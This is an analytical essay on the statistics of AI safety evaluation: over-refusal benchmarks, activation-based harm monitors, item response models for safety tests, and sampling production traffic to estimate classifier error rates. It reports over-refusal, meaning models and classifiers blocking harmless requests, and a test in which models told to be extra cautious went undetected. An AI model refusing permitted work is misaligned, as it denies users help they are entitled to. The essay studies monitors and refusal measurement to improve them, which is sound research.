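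A low correlation between benchmarks is harder to interpret. *SSP-Bench* compares its over-refusal scores with those from XSTest using Kendall's τ. This statistic is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The result was −0.163, which the paper takes as a sign that XSTest measures a different aspect of over-refusal.

That may be true, but two other explanations would produce the same result. The first is chance. The comparison covers 20 models, and with so few, τ between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.16. The second is that XSTest has become too easy. Cui and colleagues note that Llama 3 70B already answers nearly all of its 250 harmless prompts. If the models' false-alarm rates on those prompts averaged 3% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, sampling noise would account for about half of the variance.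 That noise would weaken XSTest's correlation with any other benchmark, even one that measured the same thing perfectly.

Testing each model on two random halves of XSTest would help distinguish these explanations. If the models' ranking on one half barely matches their ranking on the other, a low correlation between XSTest and another benchmark doesn't show that the two benchmarks measure different things.

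### Using other models as a control

Correlations also make it harder to evaluate monitors that read a model's internal activity. Such a monitor may detect that a request is harmful, or only that the model is about to refuse it. Models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so both kinds of monitor do well on ordinary tests, but only the first kind can catch a harmful request that the model shows no tendency to refuse.

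In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) try to separate the two with prompts on which models disagree. They tested 15 open models and 38 "readers", which are methods for turning a model's internal activity into a harm score. Some readers use the activity at the end of the user's request, and others use the activity just before the reply. One reader, Latent Guard, compares the activity with its averages for known harmful and harmless prompts.

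Mishra and colleagues first tested whether, among harmful prompts, the score was higher for those the model refused. Latent Guard's score at the end of the request had an AUROC of 0.71, while a classifier given only the words of the prompt reached 0.62. Some harmful prompts look worse than others, which raises both the score and the chance of refusal, so the 0.71 alone doesn't show that the score follows the model's decisions.

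To control for this, the researchers compared only prompts with the same consensus, meaning the share of models from other developers that refused the prompt. Latent Guard's AUROC at the end of the request fell to 0.59 and was clearly above chance in only 6 of the 15 models. Just before the reply, it fell from 0.90 to 0.76 and was still clearly above chance in 14. The score at the end of the request therefore mostly reflects what makes models in general refuse a prompt, while the score just before the reply tracks the individual model's decision.

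Consensus is an imperfect control, because it counts how many models refused a prompt and not how close the others came to refusing. Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier with no access to the models' activity, still predicted their refusals to some extent after the adjustment. Mishra and colleagues therefore rely mainly on a second statistic, which compares two models, A and B, on the prompts that one refuses and the other answers. Let π(A) be the probability that a prompt A refused gets a higher score from A's monitor than a prompt A answered, and define π(B) in the same way. Then

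Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If both monitors give every prompt the same score, Π is zero. B answered every prompt in the comparison that A refused, so a shared score that gives π(A) = 0.8 must give π(B) = 0.2. If each monitor's scores track its own model's behavior, both probabilities can exceed 0.5. For example, if both are 0.7, Π is 0.4.

For Latent Guard, the median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. The probability that the model's reply opens with a refusal, which is a direct measure of its decision, had a Π of 0.45. The medians cover 78 pairs of models, because the researchers excluded two models whose refusal labels were mostly wrong on the disputed prompts. A low Π doesn't prove that a monitor is independent of refusal, since a tendency to refuse that all the models share would also cancel out.

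The researchers then used 2,248 reworded requests to test whether the monitors catch more harmful prompts than the models refuse. For each model, they set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. Latent Guard caught a median of 44% of the harmful prompts when it read the activity just before the reply, and 23% when it read the end of the request. Compared model by model, the median gain over refusals was 7.4 points. The 12-point difference between 44% and 32% overstates the typical gain because the two medians were taken separately.

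That gain seems to come largely from reading the model's own decision more finely. Every reader with a Π of 0.25 or more had a median gain of 4 to 10 points over refusal, while none with a Π of 0.18 or less gained more than 3. The refusal labels also came from a search for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. In a check of 135 replies to harmful requests that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Some of the extra requests the monitor caught were therefore ones the model had at least partly declined.

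Across the 30 readers that weren't designed to detect refusal, the rank correlation between Π and the gain was 0.83. This is partly because the calculation pools two groups, and readers just before the reply tend to have both a higher Π and a larger gain than those at the end of the request. Within each group, the correlation was 0.63 just before the reply and 0.43 at the end of the request.

The matched comparison also depends on which harmless prompts set the threshold. Mishra and colleagues used two kinds: ordinary instructions with an alarming word added, and harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak. A simple classifier trained on 4,000 examples of activity at the end of the request caught 2 points less than the models' refusals did when both kinds set the threshold. It caught 47 points more when only the alarming-word prompts set it, and 8 points less when only the jailbreak-style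 prompts did. At the threshold set by the alarming-word prompts, the classifier flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style requests, while the models refused 4%.

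## Item response models for safety tests

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where students who sit different exams still need comparable marks. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and predicts every answer from the two. Safety researchers now fit item response models to response matrices, treating language models as the test-takers and prompts as the questions. They want to find the prompts that best separate language models, replace long tests with short ones, and compare language models that answered different prompts.

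### The two-parameter model

Let θ be a model's ability and b a prompt's difficulty. Each time the model answers the prompt, chance adds a little to its ability or takes a little away, and the response is safe if the total exceeds b. "Safe" here means refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one. If the random part follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal curve, with a spread proportional to 1/a, then

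P(safe) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

or, equivalently,

log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) describes each prompt by its difficulty, b, and its discrimination, a. When a model's ability, θ, equals b, the chance of a safe response is 50%. The discrimination determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. If every prompt has the same a, the 2PL is a regression with random effects for models and prompts.

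A verdict says most about a model's ability when it could easily have gone either way. A prompt's information measures this:

I = a²P(1 − P)

The standard error of an estimated ability is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the prompts answered. A prompt with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 1 gives these values:

| Model's ability | Chance of a safe response | Information | Such prompts needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
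|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 0.42 | 60 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 1.00 | 25 |
| 3 | 98.2% | 0.07 | 354 |

The prompt gives almost no information about a model with an ability of 3, which almost always responds safely. Higher discrimination also narrows the range of abilities that a prompt measures well. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), a study of how to score open-ended answers, notes that a prompt's information over the whole ability scale adds up to its discrimination, *a*. Doubling *a* therefore quadruples the information at the peak but concentrates it in a range about half as wide.

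Adaptive testing uses this formula to choose prompts. It starts with an average ability as its estimate for the model, gives the model the prompt that is most informative at that ability, updates the estimate and repeats. A fixed short test instead gives every model the same informative prompts.

### Fitting the model to a response matrix

The usual approach is to find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed verdicts most probable. One method alternates between two steps. It holds the abilities constant and fits a logistic regression to each column to estimate that prompt's a and b, then holds the prompts' values constant and estimates each model's θ from its row. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead estimate the prompts' values by averaging over an assumed normal distribution of abilities, and then estimate the abilities.

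In the second step, the best ability θ is the one at which the expected value of a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … equals the observed value, where aᵢ is the discrimination of prompt i and xᵢ is 1 if the response to it is safe and 0 otherwise. An ability is therefore a weighted score on a different scale, with more weight on prompts that have higher discrimination.

The verdicts don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) show in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination. Analysts often set the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, so an ability of 1 means one standard deviation above the average of the models in that study.

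Small cohorts cause a more serious problem. Suppose four models have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and only the two with higher abilities respond safely to a prompt. With a difficulty of 0, the probability of this pattern is 26% if the discrimination is 1, 85% if it is 5 and over 99.9% if it is 20. The probability keeps rising with the discrimination, so the best-fitting value is infinite, even though a prompt with a discrimination of 1 would produce the same pattern in about a quarter of such tests.

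Exam developers often have thousands of test-takers, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had at most 192 models for 5,255 prompts. They therefore used priors, which are assumptions about plausible values that make extreme estimates less extreme. To check whether the priors helped, they split the models in half and fitted each half separately. They picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half and looked at how much of that discrimination remained in the other.

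| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | Retained with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The loss is again regression to the mean, and even with priors, a quarter to a third of the apparent discrimination disappears. This check may also overstate the improvement, because a prior strong enough to give every prompt the same discrimination would score 100% and be useless for choosing prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most estimates unchanged, but correlating the discriminations from the two halves would be a more direct test.

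Running the same models more times can't replace a larger cohort. Takayama and Shimizu note that repeated queries may reduce the noise in a cell but don't add an independent test-taker.

### The factors behind eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate 2PL to each of eight benchmarks, which gave each model eight ability estimates. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with a valid verdict on every prompt, to look for a few underlying quantities that could account for the correlations between abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

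| Name given to the factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, OR-Bench's hard subset (reversed) |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so the two benchmarks rank models similarly. Both abilities correlate negatively with ability on OR-Bench's hard subset, with coefficients between −0.67 and −0.77. High ability on that subset means answering harmless prompts, so models that do better on the other two benchmarks tend to refuse more harmless prompts. Cui and colleagues found the same pattern in refusal rates.

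The number of factors is uncertain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted item response models with one to four abilities directly to all the verdicts. Adding a second ability greatly improved predictions for models left out of the fit, a third helped about half as much, and a fourth helped little. Two abilities scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The researchers consider it well established only that there are at least two abilities.

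The factor names are even less certain. AdvBench consists of harmful requests and Health-ORSC of health questions, but they are the only two benchmarks in the study that used string matching to score responses, so their shared factor may partly reflect how a model words its refusals. Scoring both with a language-model judge would show whether the factor still appears.

The 77% also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Five of the eight test whether models refuse harmful requests, and a set with more truthfulness tests would give a different split between the factors.

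### Why harmful and harmless prompts need two abilities

Signal detection theory explains the negative correlations. With logistic curves in place of normal ones, let s be a model's sensitivity and c its criterion. Then

log odds of refusing a harmful prompt = s/2 − c

log odds of answering a harmless prompt = s/2 + c

Three models with the same sensitivity, s = 4, give these rates:

| Criterion | Refuses harmful prompts | Answers harmless prompts | Average |
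|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 84% |
| 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| −1 | 95% | 73% | 84% |

A 2PL with positive discriminations predicts that a model with higher ability does better on every prompt, but no ordering of these three models fits that prediction. If the analyst allows negative discriminations, the 2PL can fit, but "ability" then means readiness to refuse. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single dimension to all eight benchmarks, HarmBench loaded at +0.92, SORRY-Bench at +0.90 and OR-Bench's hard subset at −0.64, so a model could move up this scale by refusing everything.

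Two abilities, s and c, describe how a model responds to both kinds of prompt. A test with only harmful prompts can't separate them, because the responses depend on them only through s/2 − c. One ability may then seem enough to explain the results, even if models differ in both.

Averaging the benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged the HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench abilities and tested how well 25 adaptively chosen prompts recovered the ranking of models by that average. The rank correlation was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench score before averaging. The reversed average is easier to measure because all three scores then increase with refusal. But a model that refuses everything gets the highest score, so an operator who wants many hits and few false alarms needs to see both rates.

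Another option is to model readiness as something a system can have too much or too little of. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) do this in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* by multiplying a rising logistic curve by a falling one. They applied it to traits such as risk aversion, but it also suits a matched pair of prompts. Suppose a model with readiness r starts to refuse the harmful prompt at about −2 and the harmless one at about 2. With a discrimination of 2, and before a final rescaling that brings the peak to 100%, the chance of getting both right is

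| Readiness to refuse | Chance of getting both prompts right |
|---|---|
| −2 | 50% |
| 0 | 96% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 2% |

If the upper limit goes to infinity, only the rising curve is left, which is the ordinary two-parameter logistic (2PL) model. The two-sided model handles differences in readiness, but a system with better sensitivity would do well over a wider range of readiness, so the two-sided model would still need a second parameter for each system.

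### How much a short test can save

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues tested adaptive selection on six benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). In each of 70 to 100 random splits, they set aside ten models, fitted the 2PL to the rest and ranked the ten with a short test. The table shows how many adaptive prompts they needed for an average rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking. The last column gives the correlation for the same number of randomly chosen prompts.

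| Benchmark | Models | Prompts | Adaptive prompts needed | Correlation with random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.97 (at 3,000) |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

Spagliardi and colleagues report needing 80% to 99.9% fewer prompts than the full benchmarks. This range excludes SafetyBench and HarmBench; on HarmBench, random prompts did just as well. Fixed subsets needed 80% to 99.8% fewer prompts. Much of the reduction requires no item response model. On AIR-Bench, for example, 38 random prompts gave a correlation of 0.93 with 99.3% fewer prompts than the full benchmark.

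A correlation of 0.90 also allows noticeable ranking errors. If one of ten models moves three places and the others keep their relative order, the correlation is 0.93, and a move of four places lowers it to 0.88.

The SafetyBench result may come from the small cohort. With ten of the 29 models set aside, only 19 remained to estimate the discrimination of 11,435 prompts, so many of the highest values were probably due to chance. About 556 random prompts were enough for a correlation of 0.90. Random prompts did equally well whether the researchers ranked models by raw score or by fitted ability, so the problem seems to be the choice of prompts. However, adaptive selection worked on the biology test, which had just as few models.

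Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to recover the full benchmark's score as well as its ranking. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench's hard subset, ten adaptively chosen prompts gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 prompts, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. The researchers also built a fixed 25-prompt test for each of the three factors. Compared with random prompts, these tests reduced the typical error from 0.062 to 0.047 for refusal strictness, but only from 0.067 to 0.065 for contextual harm.

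Spagliardi and colleagues also claim that abilities separate models whose raw scores are all near 100%. On the Anthropic prompts, 67 of 77 models score above 95%, and their abilities range from 1.19 to 6.06. Models that score 95.7% and 99.9% can differ in ability by nearly five units. But the raw scores already distinguish these two models, which give 43 and 1 unsafe responses out of 1,000. The log odds of the raw scores differ by 3.8, so most of the gap in ability probably comes from the logistic scale, which stretches differences near 100%. At a score of 99.9%, one more unsafe response lowers the log odds by 0.7.

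### What selection by information leaves out

Both studies discarded prompts on which the models varied little or not at all, because such prompts can't help rank those models. Suppose every model refuses the same 60 of 100 harmful prompts, and the average refusal rate on the other 40 is 50%. Discarding the 60 lowers the average refusal rate from 80% to 50% without changing the ranking. An evaluator can still count the discarded prompts when scoring a new model, but only by assuming that it would refuse them too.

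The discarded prompts matter for safety. A harmful prompt that every model answers exposes a weakness in all of them, and one that every model refuses could reveal a serious fault in a future model. Whether a prompt is discarded also depends on the cohort of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept 5,067 prompts for the full cohort, but 12 of these showed no variation among the 134 models in their factor analysis.

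Choosing prompts by information can also worsen a benchmark's faults. With a discrimination of 2, a prompt that half the models refuse has an information of 1.00 at the average ability, while one that 99% refuse has 0.04. Clearly harmful prompts tend to be like the latter. Arguably harmful prompts separate strict models from lenient ones, so they may make up a larger share of a short test selected this way than of the original benchmark.

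A short test that reproduces the full benchmark score perfectly still has the benchmark's sampling problems. If a tenth of the "harmful" prompts are really harmless, the short test predicts a hit rate that counts them as harmful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise point out that reproducing a benchmark with fewer prompts doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

### Separating hard prompts from hard languages

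A low hit rate in Swahili could mean that models are less safe in Swahili, or that a few prompts changed in translation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, extend the 2PL to tell these apart. The log odds of a safe response become

a × [(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]

where

- θ is the model's ability in English, and δ is how much that ability changes in another language
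- b is the prompt's difficulty in English
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language for all prompts
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in that language

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of responding safely in English to a prompt with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. In a language with δ = −0.2 and γ = 0.3, the chance is 73%, and if the prompt also has a τ of 0.6, it is 45%.

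Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models on 315 harmful prompts from MultiJail in ten languages. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten responses per prompt. τ was substantial for 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but six of the most extreme cases were severe mistranslations, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car".

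The verdicts alone can't separate γ from τ, because raising τ by 0.5 for every prompt in a language and lowering γ by 0.5 gives the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchors, which are prompts that seemed equally difficult in every language, and held their τ close to zero. This still leaves γ and δ interchangeable, so separating them requires another constraint or prior.

They tested their choice of anchors on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had a language-specific difficulty. When those difficulties went equally in both directions, at most 4% of the chosen anchors were wrong. When they all went in one direction and affected half the prompts, 60% were wrong, which is worse than picking at random. In a simulation that resembled the real data, between 2.5% and 27% were wrong.

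Many individual diagnoses also depend on the choice of reference language. When the model was refitted with other languages in place of English, pairs of lists of the 100 largest values of τ shared about 55 entries on average, far more than chance would produce.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety is mainly one-dimensional, because a single factor dominated the MultiJail verdicts. This is compatible with the evidence for at least two abilities, since MultiJail was meant to contain only harmful prompts and so can't separate sensitivity from readiness to refuse. Some of its prompts may not be harmful, though. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless, and the analysis counts refusing those as safe.

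### Related models as separate test-takers

Zhang and colleagues also found that 22 of the 61 configurations (36%) gave more unsafe responses in English than in any other language. These were all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two from Claude. That share therefore depends heavily on how many Grok configurations the study included.

Two settings of the same model differed in ability by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.465 for different models with similar overall rates. If settings of the same model were interchangeable, treating all 61 settings as independent would make standard errors about half as large as they should be. Zhang and colleagues refitted the item response model with one setting for each of the 16 models, and no model moved more than one place in the ranking. The abilities changed by 0.58 on average, but the old and new values have a correlation of 0.999, so most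 of the change probably comes from a change in the scale's zero point or unit. The sample is still small, with 16 models from five developers.

The larger cohorts also contain related models. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 are from the Qwen family, and two other entries seem to be the same model under different names. When researchers split such a cohort at random, many of the models they set aside are closely related to models in the fitting data. The measured accuracy of a short test may then overstate its accuracy for a model from a new developer.

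Leaving out a whole family at a time is a stricter test than hiding random cells of the matrix. Zhang and colleagues' full model predicted randomly hidden cells with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.894 for the best simple method. When they hid an entire family, the full model's AUROC fell to 0.834, below the 0.863 achieved by the average safe rate for each prompt and language.

### When an ability does not depend on the prompts

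The main attraction of item response models is that, in the ideal case, they make abilities comparable even when the tested models answer different prompts. Suppose two tested models have an ability of 1 and every prompt has a discrimination of 1. The model given prompts with a difficulty of 0 responds safely 73% of the time, and the model given prompts with a difficulty of 2 does so 27% of the time. Once the difficulties are known, both results give an estimated ability of 1.

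This requires the right response curve. Suppose a lenient judge labels 20% of unsafe responses as safe, so even a very weak model appears to pass a fifth of the time. A model with an ability of 0 then seems to pass 90% of prompts with a difficulty of −2 and 30% of those with a difficulty of 2. A 2PL with the correct difficulties would estimate its ability at 0.25 from the easy prompts and 1.13 from the hard ones. This may be a problem for HarmBench, the only one of the eight benchmarks on which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got a better fit by adding a minimum pass rate.

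The item response model also assumes that a tested model's responses to different prompts are independent, given its ability. Paraphrases of one request break this assumption. An adaptive test is especially vulnerable because if one paraphrase is highly informative, the others will be too. The test may therefore select all of them and count nearly the same verdict several times.

Separately fitted scales also have to be linked. If two studies each set the average ability of their own models to 0, and the second study's models are safer by one unit, then a prompt with a difficulty of 1 in the first study has a difficulty of 0 in the second. An analyst can estimate this shift from prompts that appear in both studies and add it to every ability and difficulty in the second study.

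Linking works only if the shared prompts work the same way in both groups. Suppose developers trained the second group's models on ten of the 40 shared prompts, which made each of those ten two units easier for these models. The average difficulty of the shared prompts then falls by an extra 0.5 units, and the link would make every model in the second group look 0.5 units safer than it is on other prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the difficulties and discriminations they estimated apply only to the models they tested.

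A fitted item response model can help detect prompts that work differently for one system, since failing easy prompts while passing hard ones is improbable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models they had told to be extra cautious during a test. With a threshold that flagged 10% of normal models, they detected 90% of cases in which the caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, but only 35% when it applied to every prompt. A model that refuses more of everything looks like an ordinary model with higher ability.

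Even when all these conditions hold, predicting a classifier's hit rate for an operator's users requires the difficulty and discrimination of the prompts they send, as well as the classifier's ability. In the ideal case, the same ability of 1 gave hit rates of 73% and 27%.

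## Estimating rates for the population that matters

Operators can estimate how often a classifier will make mistakes on their traffic by sampling that traffic. They have to define the target population, divide it into groups called strata, sample prompts from each, label them, weight the results and calculate an uncertainty interval for the estimate.

### Choosing the target

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports several false-alarm figures for classifiers that Anthropic trained to block chemical-weapons information. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. They flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All three can be correct because each applies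 to a different population.

An operator can use the false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic to estimate how often the classifier will block harmless requests overall, but that rate is a poor guide to how it will affect small groups of users. If 0.1% of harmless requests resembled GPQA's chemistry questions, they would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall false-alarm rate, even though the classifier would block a quarter of them.

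A rate for one harm category, such as the share of fraud requests that a classifier catches, supports a claim about that category. The category needs a narrow definition. For example, "harmless chemistry questions" is too broad because it covers the chemistry questions in both MMLU and GPQA, whose false-alarm rates differ by a factor of 17.

A deliberately hard set, such as OR-Bench's hard subset, can be used to compare versions on those prompts, but not to make claims about everyday use. For example, the blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that safety-classifier triggers on FrontierBench, a benchmark of difficult coding tasks, dropped from 42% to 5%. That is good news for people with similar tasks, but 5% isn't an estimate of the trigger rate for coding requests in general.

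### Strata and weights

Suppose an operator wants to estimate how often a classifier will flag next month's harmless requests to a coding assistant, of which 95% are ordinary and 5% borderline. The operator draws 100 prompts at random from each group, and the classifier flags 1 ordinary prompt and 20 borderline ones. The raw rate is 21 out of 200, or 10.5%. Weighting each group's rate by its share of traffic gives 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

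Unequal weights usually cost precision. If each prompt has a weight w, the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Each ordinary prompt here represents 0.95% of the traffic and each borderline prompt 0.05%, so the effective sample size is about 110. If the two strata had the same false-alarm rate, the weighted estimate from 200 prompts would be only as precise as one from a random sample of about 110.

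When the rates differ, that formula can be too pessimistic. The standard error of the weighted rate is

√(W₁²r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + W₂²r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂)

where W is a stratum's share of the target population, r its rate and n the number of prompts tested. This is 0.97 points in the example, almost the same as for a random sample of 200 with the same overall rate. Verdicts on borderline prompts vary more, so the extra borderline prompts make up for the unequal weights. The best division of 200 prompts is in proportion to W√(r(1 − r)), or about 165 ordinary prompts and 35 borderline ones, which would lower the standard error to 0.81 points.

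An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate runs from 0.06% to 3.8%, but this approximation is poor when a stratum has only one false alarm. A better method starts with an exact binomial interval for each stratum. For the upper limit, it multiplies the distance between each stratum's rate and upper limit by the stratum's share, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. Adding this to the estimate gives the combined upper limit, and the lower limit is calculated the same way. This gives an interval of about 1% to 6%, and nearly all of its upper half comes from uncertainty about ordinary prompts.

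The shares are also estimates. If the operator got the 5% by sorting 400 random harmless requests and finding 20 borderline ones, the true share could be between 3.3% and 7.6%. With the two rates held constant, the overall rate could then be between 1.6% and 2.4%.

Researchers sometimes weight results by the makeup of the benchmark instead. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines XSTest's two error rates into one, with weights of 250/450 for refusing harmless prompts and 200/450 for complying with harmful ones. A model that refuses 10% of harmless prompts and complies with 2% of harmful ones would score 6.4%, and a model with those rates swapped would score 5.6%. In traffic with 1% harmful prompts, their overall error rates would be 9.9% and 2.1%. Weighting by traffic still counts both kinds of error as equally serious, so it is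 better to publish the two rates separately.

### How many prompts a rare false alarm requires

A classifier that makes no false alarms on a test may still have a false-alarm rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about

3 ÷ n

A perfect result on 250 harmless prompts, the number in XSTest, only shows that the false positive rate is below 1.2% for prompts of that kind. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 prompts without an error, or about 4,700 with one error.

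A good classifier can easily fail such a test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 3,000 harmless prompts. Measuring that rate to within a fifth of its value requires about 96 false alarms, and so about 190,000 harmless prompts.

The bound also assumes a random sample of the target population. With no false alarms among 100 ordinary and 100 borderline prompts, the bound for the coding assistant's traffic is 2.8%, because only 100 of the prompts represent 95% of the traffic. Using 3/200 would give 1.5%, which is too low. Related prompts also make the bound less reliable, as they do any standard error.

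### Rates that developers have published

Developers have published several rates from real traffic, but they differ in what they count.

| Classifier | Traffic | Figure | Sample size published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-weapons classifiers, January 2025 | Claude.ai, Free and Pro users | 0.38 points more refusals per 100 conversations | 5,000 conversations |
| Two-stage system with a probe, December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% of queries flagged | no |
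| Fable 5's launch classifiers, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | triggered in less than 5% of sessions | no |
| Fable 5's revised biology classifier, August 2026 | Anthropic's products | about 85% fewer biology fallbacks | no |

An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 extra refusals. If the classifiers removed no refusals, the 95% interval for the increase is 0.23 to 0.59 points. Sharma and colleagues also show how much the figure depends on the classifier's settings and scope. An earlier prototype tuned for robustness refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. With the improved method but a different set of rules, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%.

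Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the 0.05% in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, after running a later system on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They describe it as much lower than the earlier 0.38%, but the 0.05% is per query and the 0.38% is per conversation. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, a conversation of eight queries would have a 0.4% chance of at least one flag. Flags probably cluster within conversations, so the actual rate per conversation would be lower, but the difference in units could still explain a good part of the gap.

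Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older system, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system's rate of 0.05% is about a third lower. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final one. The traffic may have changed between these measurements, so small differences between the four systems may not be due to their designs.

The 0.05% includes correctly flagged queries, so the share flagged by mistake is lower. The sampling error of the 0.05% figure depends on the number of queries, which is unpublished. With 10,000 queries, the 95% interval would be 0.016% to 0.12%, and with a million it would be 0.046% to 0.055%. A month of production traffic presumably contains enough queries that the choice of month and users matters more than sampling error.

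For Fable 5, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a rate per session. The rate counts every trigger of the cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation classifiers. Distillation classifiers look for attempts to copy the model's abilities. A trigger hands the request to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. If each session had 20 requests with independent triggers, and 5% of sessions had at least one trigger, about 0.26% of requests would trigger a classifier.

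Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an 85% reduction in biology fallbacks but not the rates before and after. The reduction could be from 2% of sessions to 0.3%, or from 0.2% to 0.03%. The reduction in false alarms may also differ from 85%. If 10 of every 100 original fallbacks were intended and the new classifier still makes them, false alarms fell from 90 to 5, or by 94%. If the new classifier misses some harmful requests that the old one caught, the reduction in false alarms is smaller.

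The developer's definition also affects what counts as a false alarm. In its September 2026 documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". In August, Anthropic was still deliberately blocking virology and toxicology requests that could serve good or bad ends. Under that definition, blocking a vaccine researcher's question about a virus is not a false alarm, even if the researcher means no harm.

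### Finding rare harmful prompts

Hit rates are harder to estimate from traffic because harmful prompts are rare. If 0.2% of prompts are harmful, a random sample of 2,000 contains about four. An operator can find more by oversampling prompts with high classifier scores, then correct for the oversampling by weighting each labelled prompt by the inverse of its selection probability.

Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of a million prompts, and reviewers label 1,000 flagged prompts and 1,000 others.

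| Stratum | Prompts | Labelled | Found harmful | Weight of each | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 990 | 990 |

Weighting lowers the hit rate from 99% (120 out of 121) to 55% (1,200 ÷ 2,190) and the false-alarm rate from 47% (880 out of 1,879) to 0.88%.

The estimated false-alarm rate is fairly precise, but the estimated hit rate depends almost entirely on the one harmful prompt that the reviewers found in the unflagged sample. It would have been 100% if they had found none and 38% if they had found two.

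The operator can reduce this problem by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where most misses are likely to be. In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the unflagged prompts that reached the second stage would be a natural group to sample this way, since the first stage sent on about 5.5% of traffic and only a small part of that was flagged. In the invented example, suppose 40,000 unflagged prompts score just below the threshold. Reviewers label 500 of them and find 12 harmful ones. Each has a weight of 80, so together they represent an estimated 960 harmful prompts. Reviewers also label 500 of the remaining 950,000 and find none. The estimated hit rate is now 56%, and no single label has much influence on it.

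However, finding no harmful prompts in a sample of 500 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%, or 5,700 harmful prompts among the 950,000. The hit rate could then be as low as 15%. Ruling this out would take many more labels from the lowest-scoring stratum, or a second method of finding harmful prompts there, such as user reports or a different kind of classifier.

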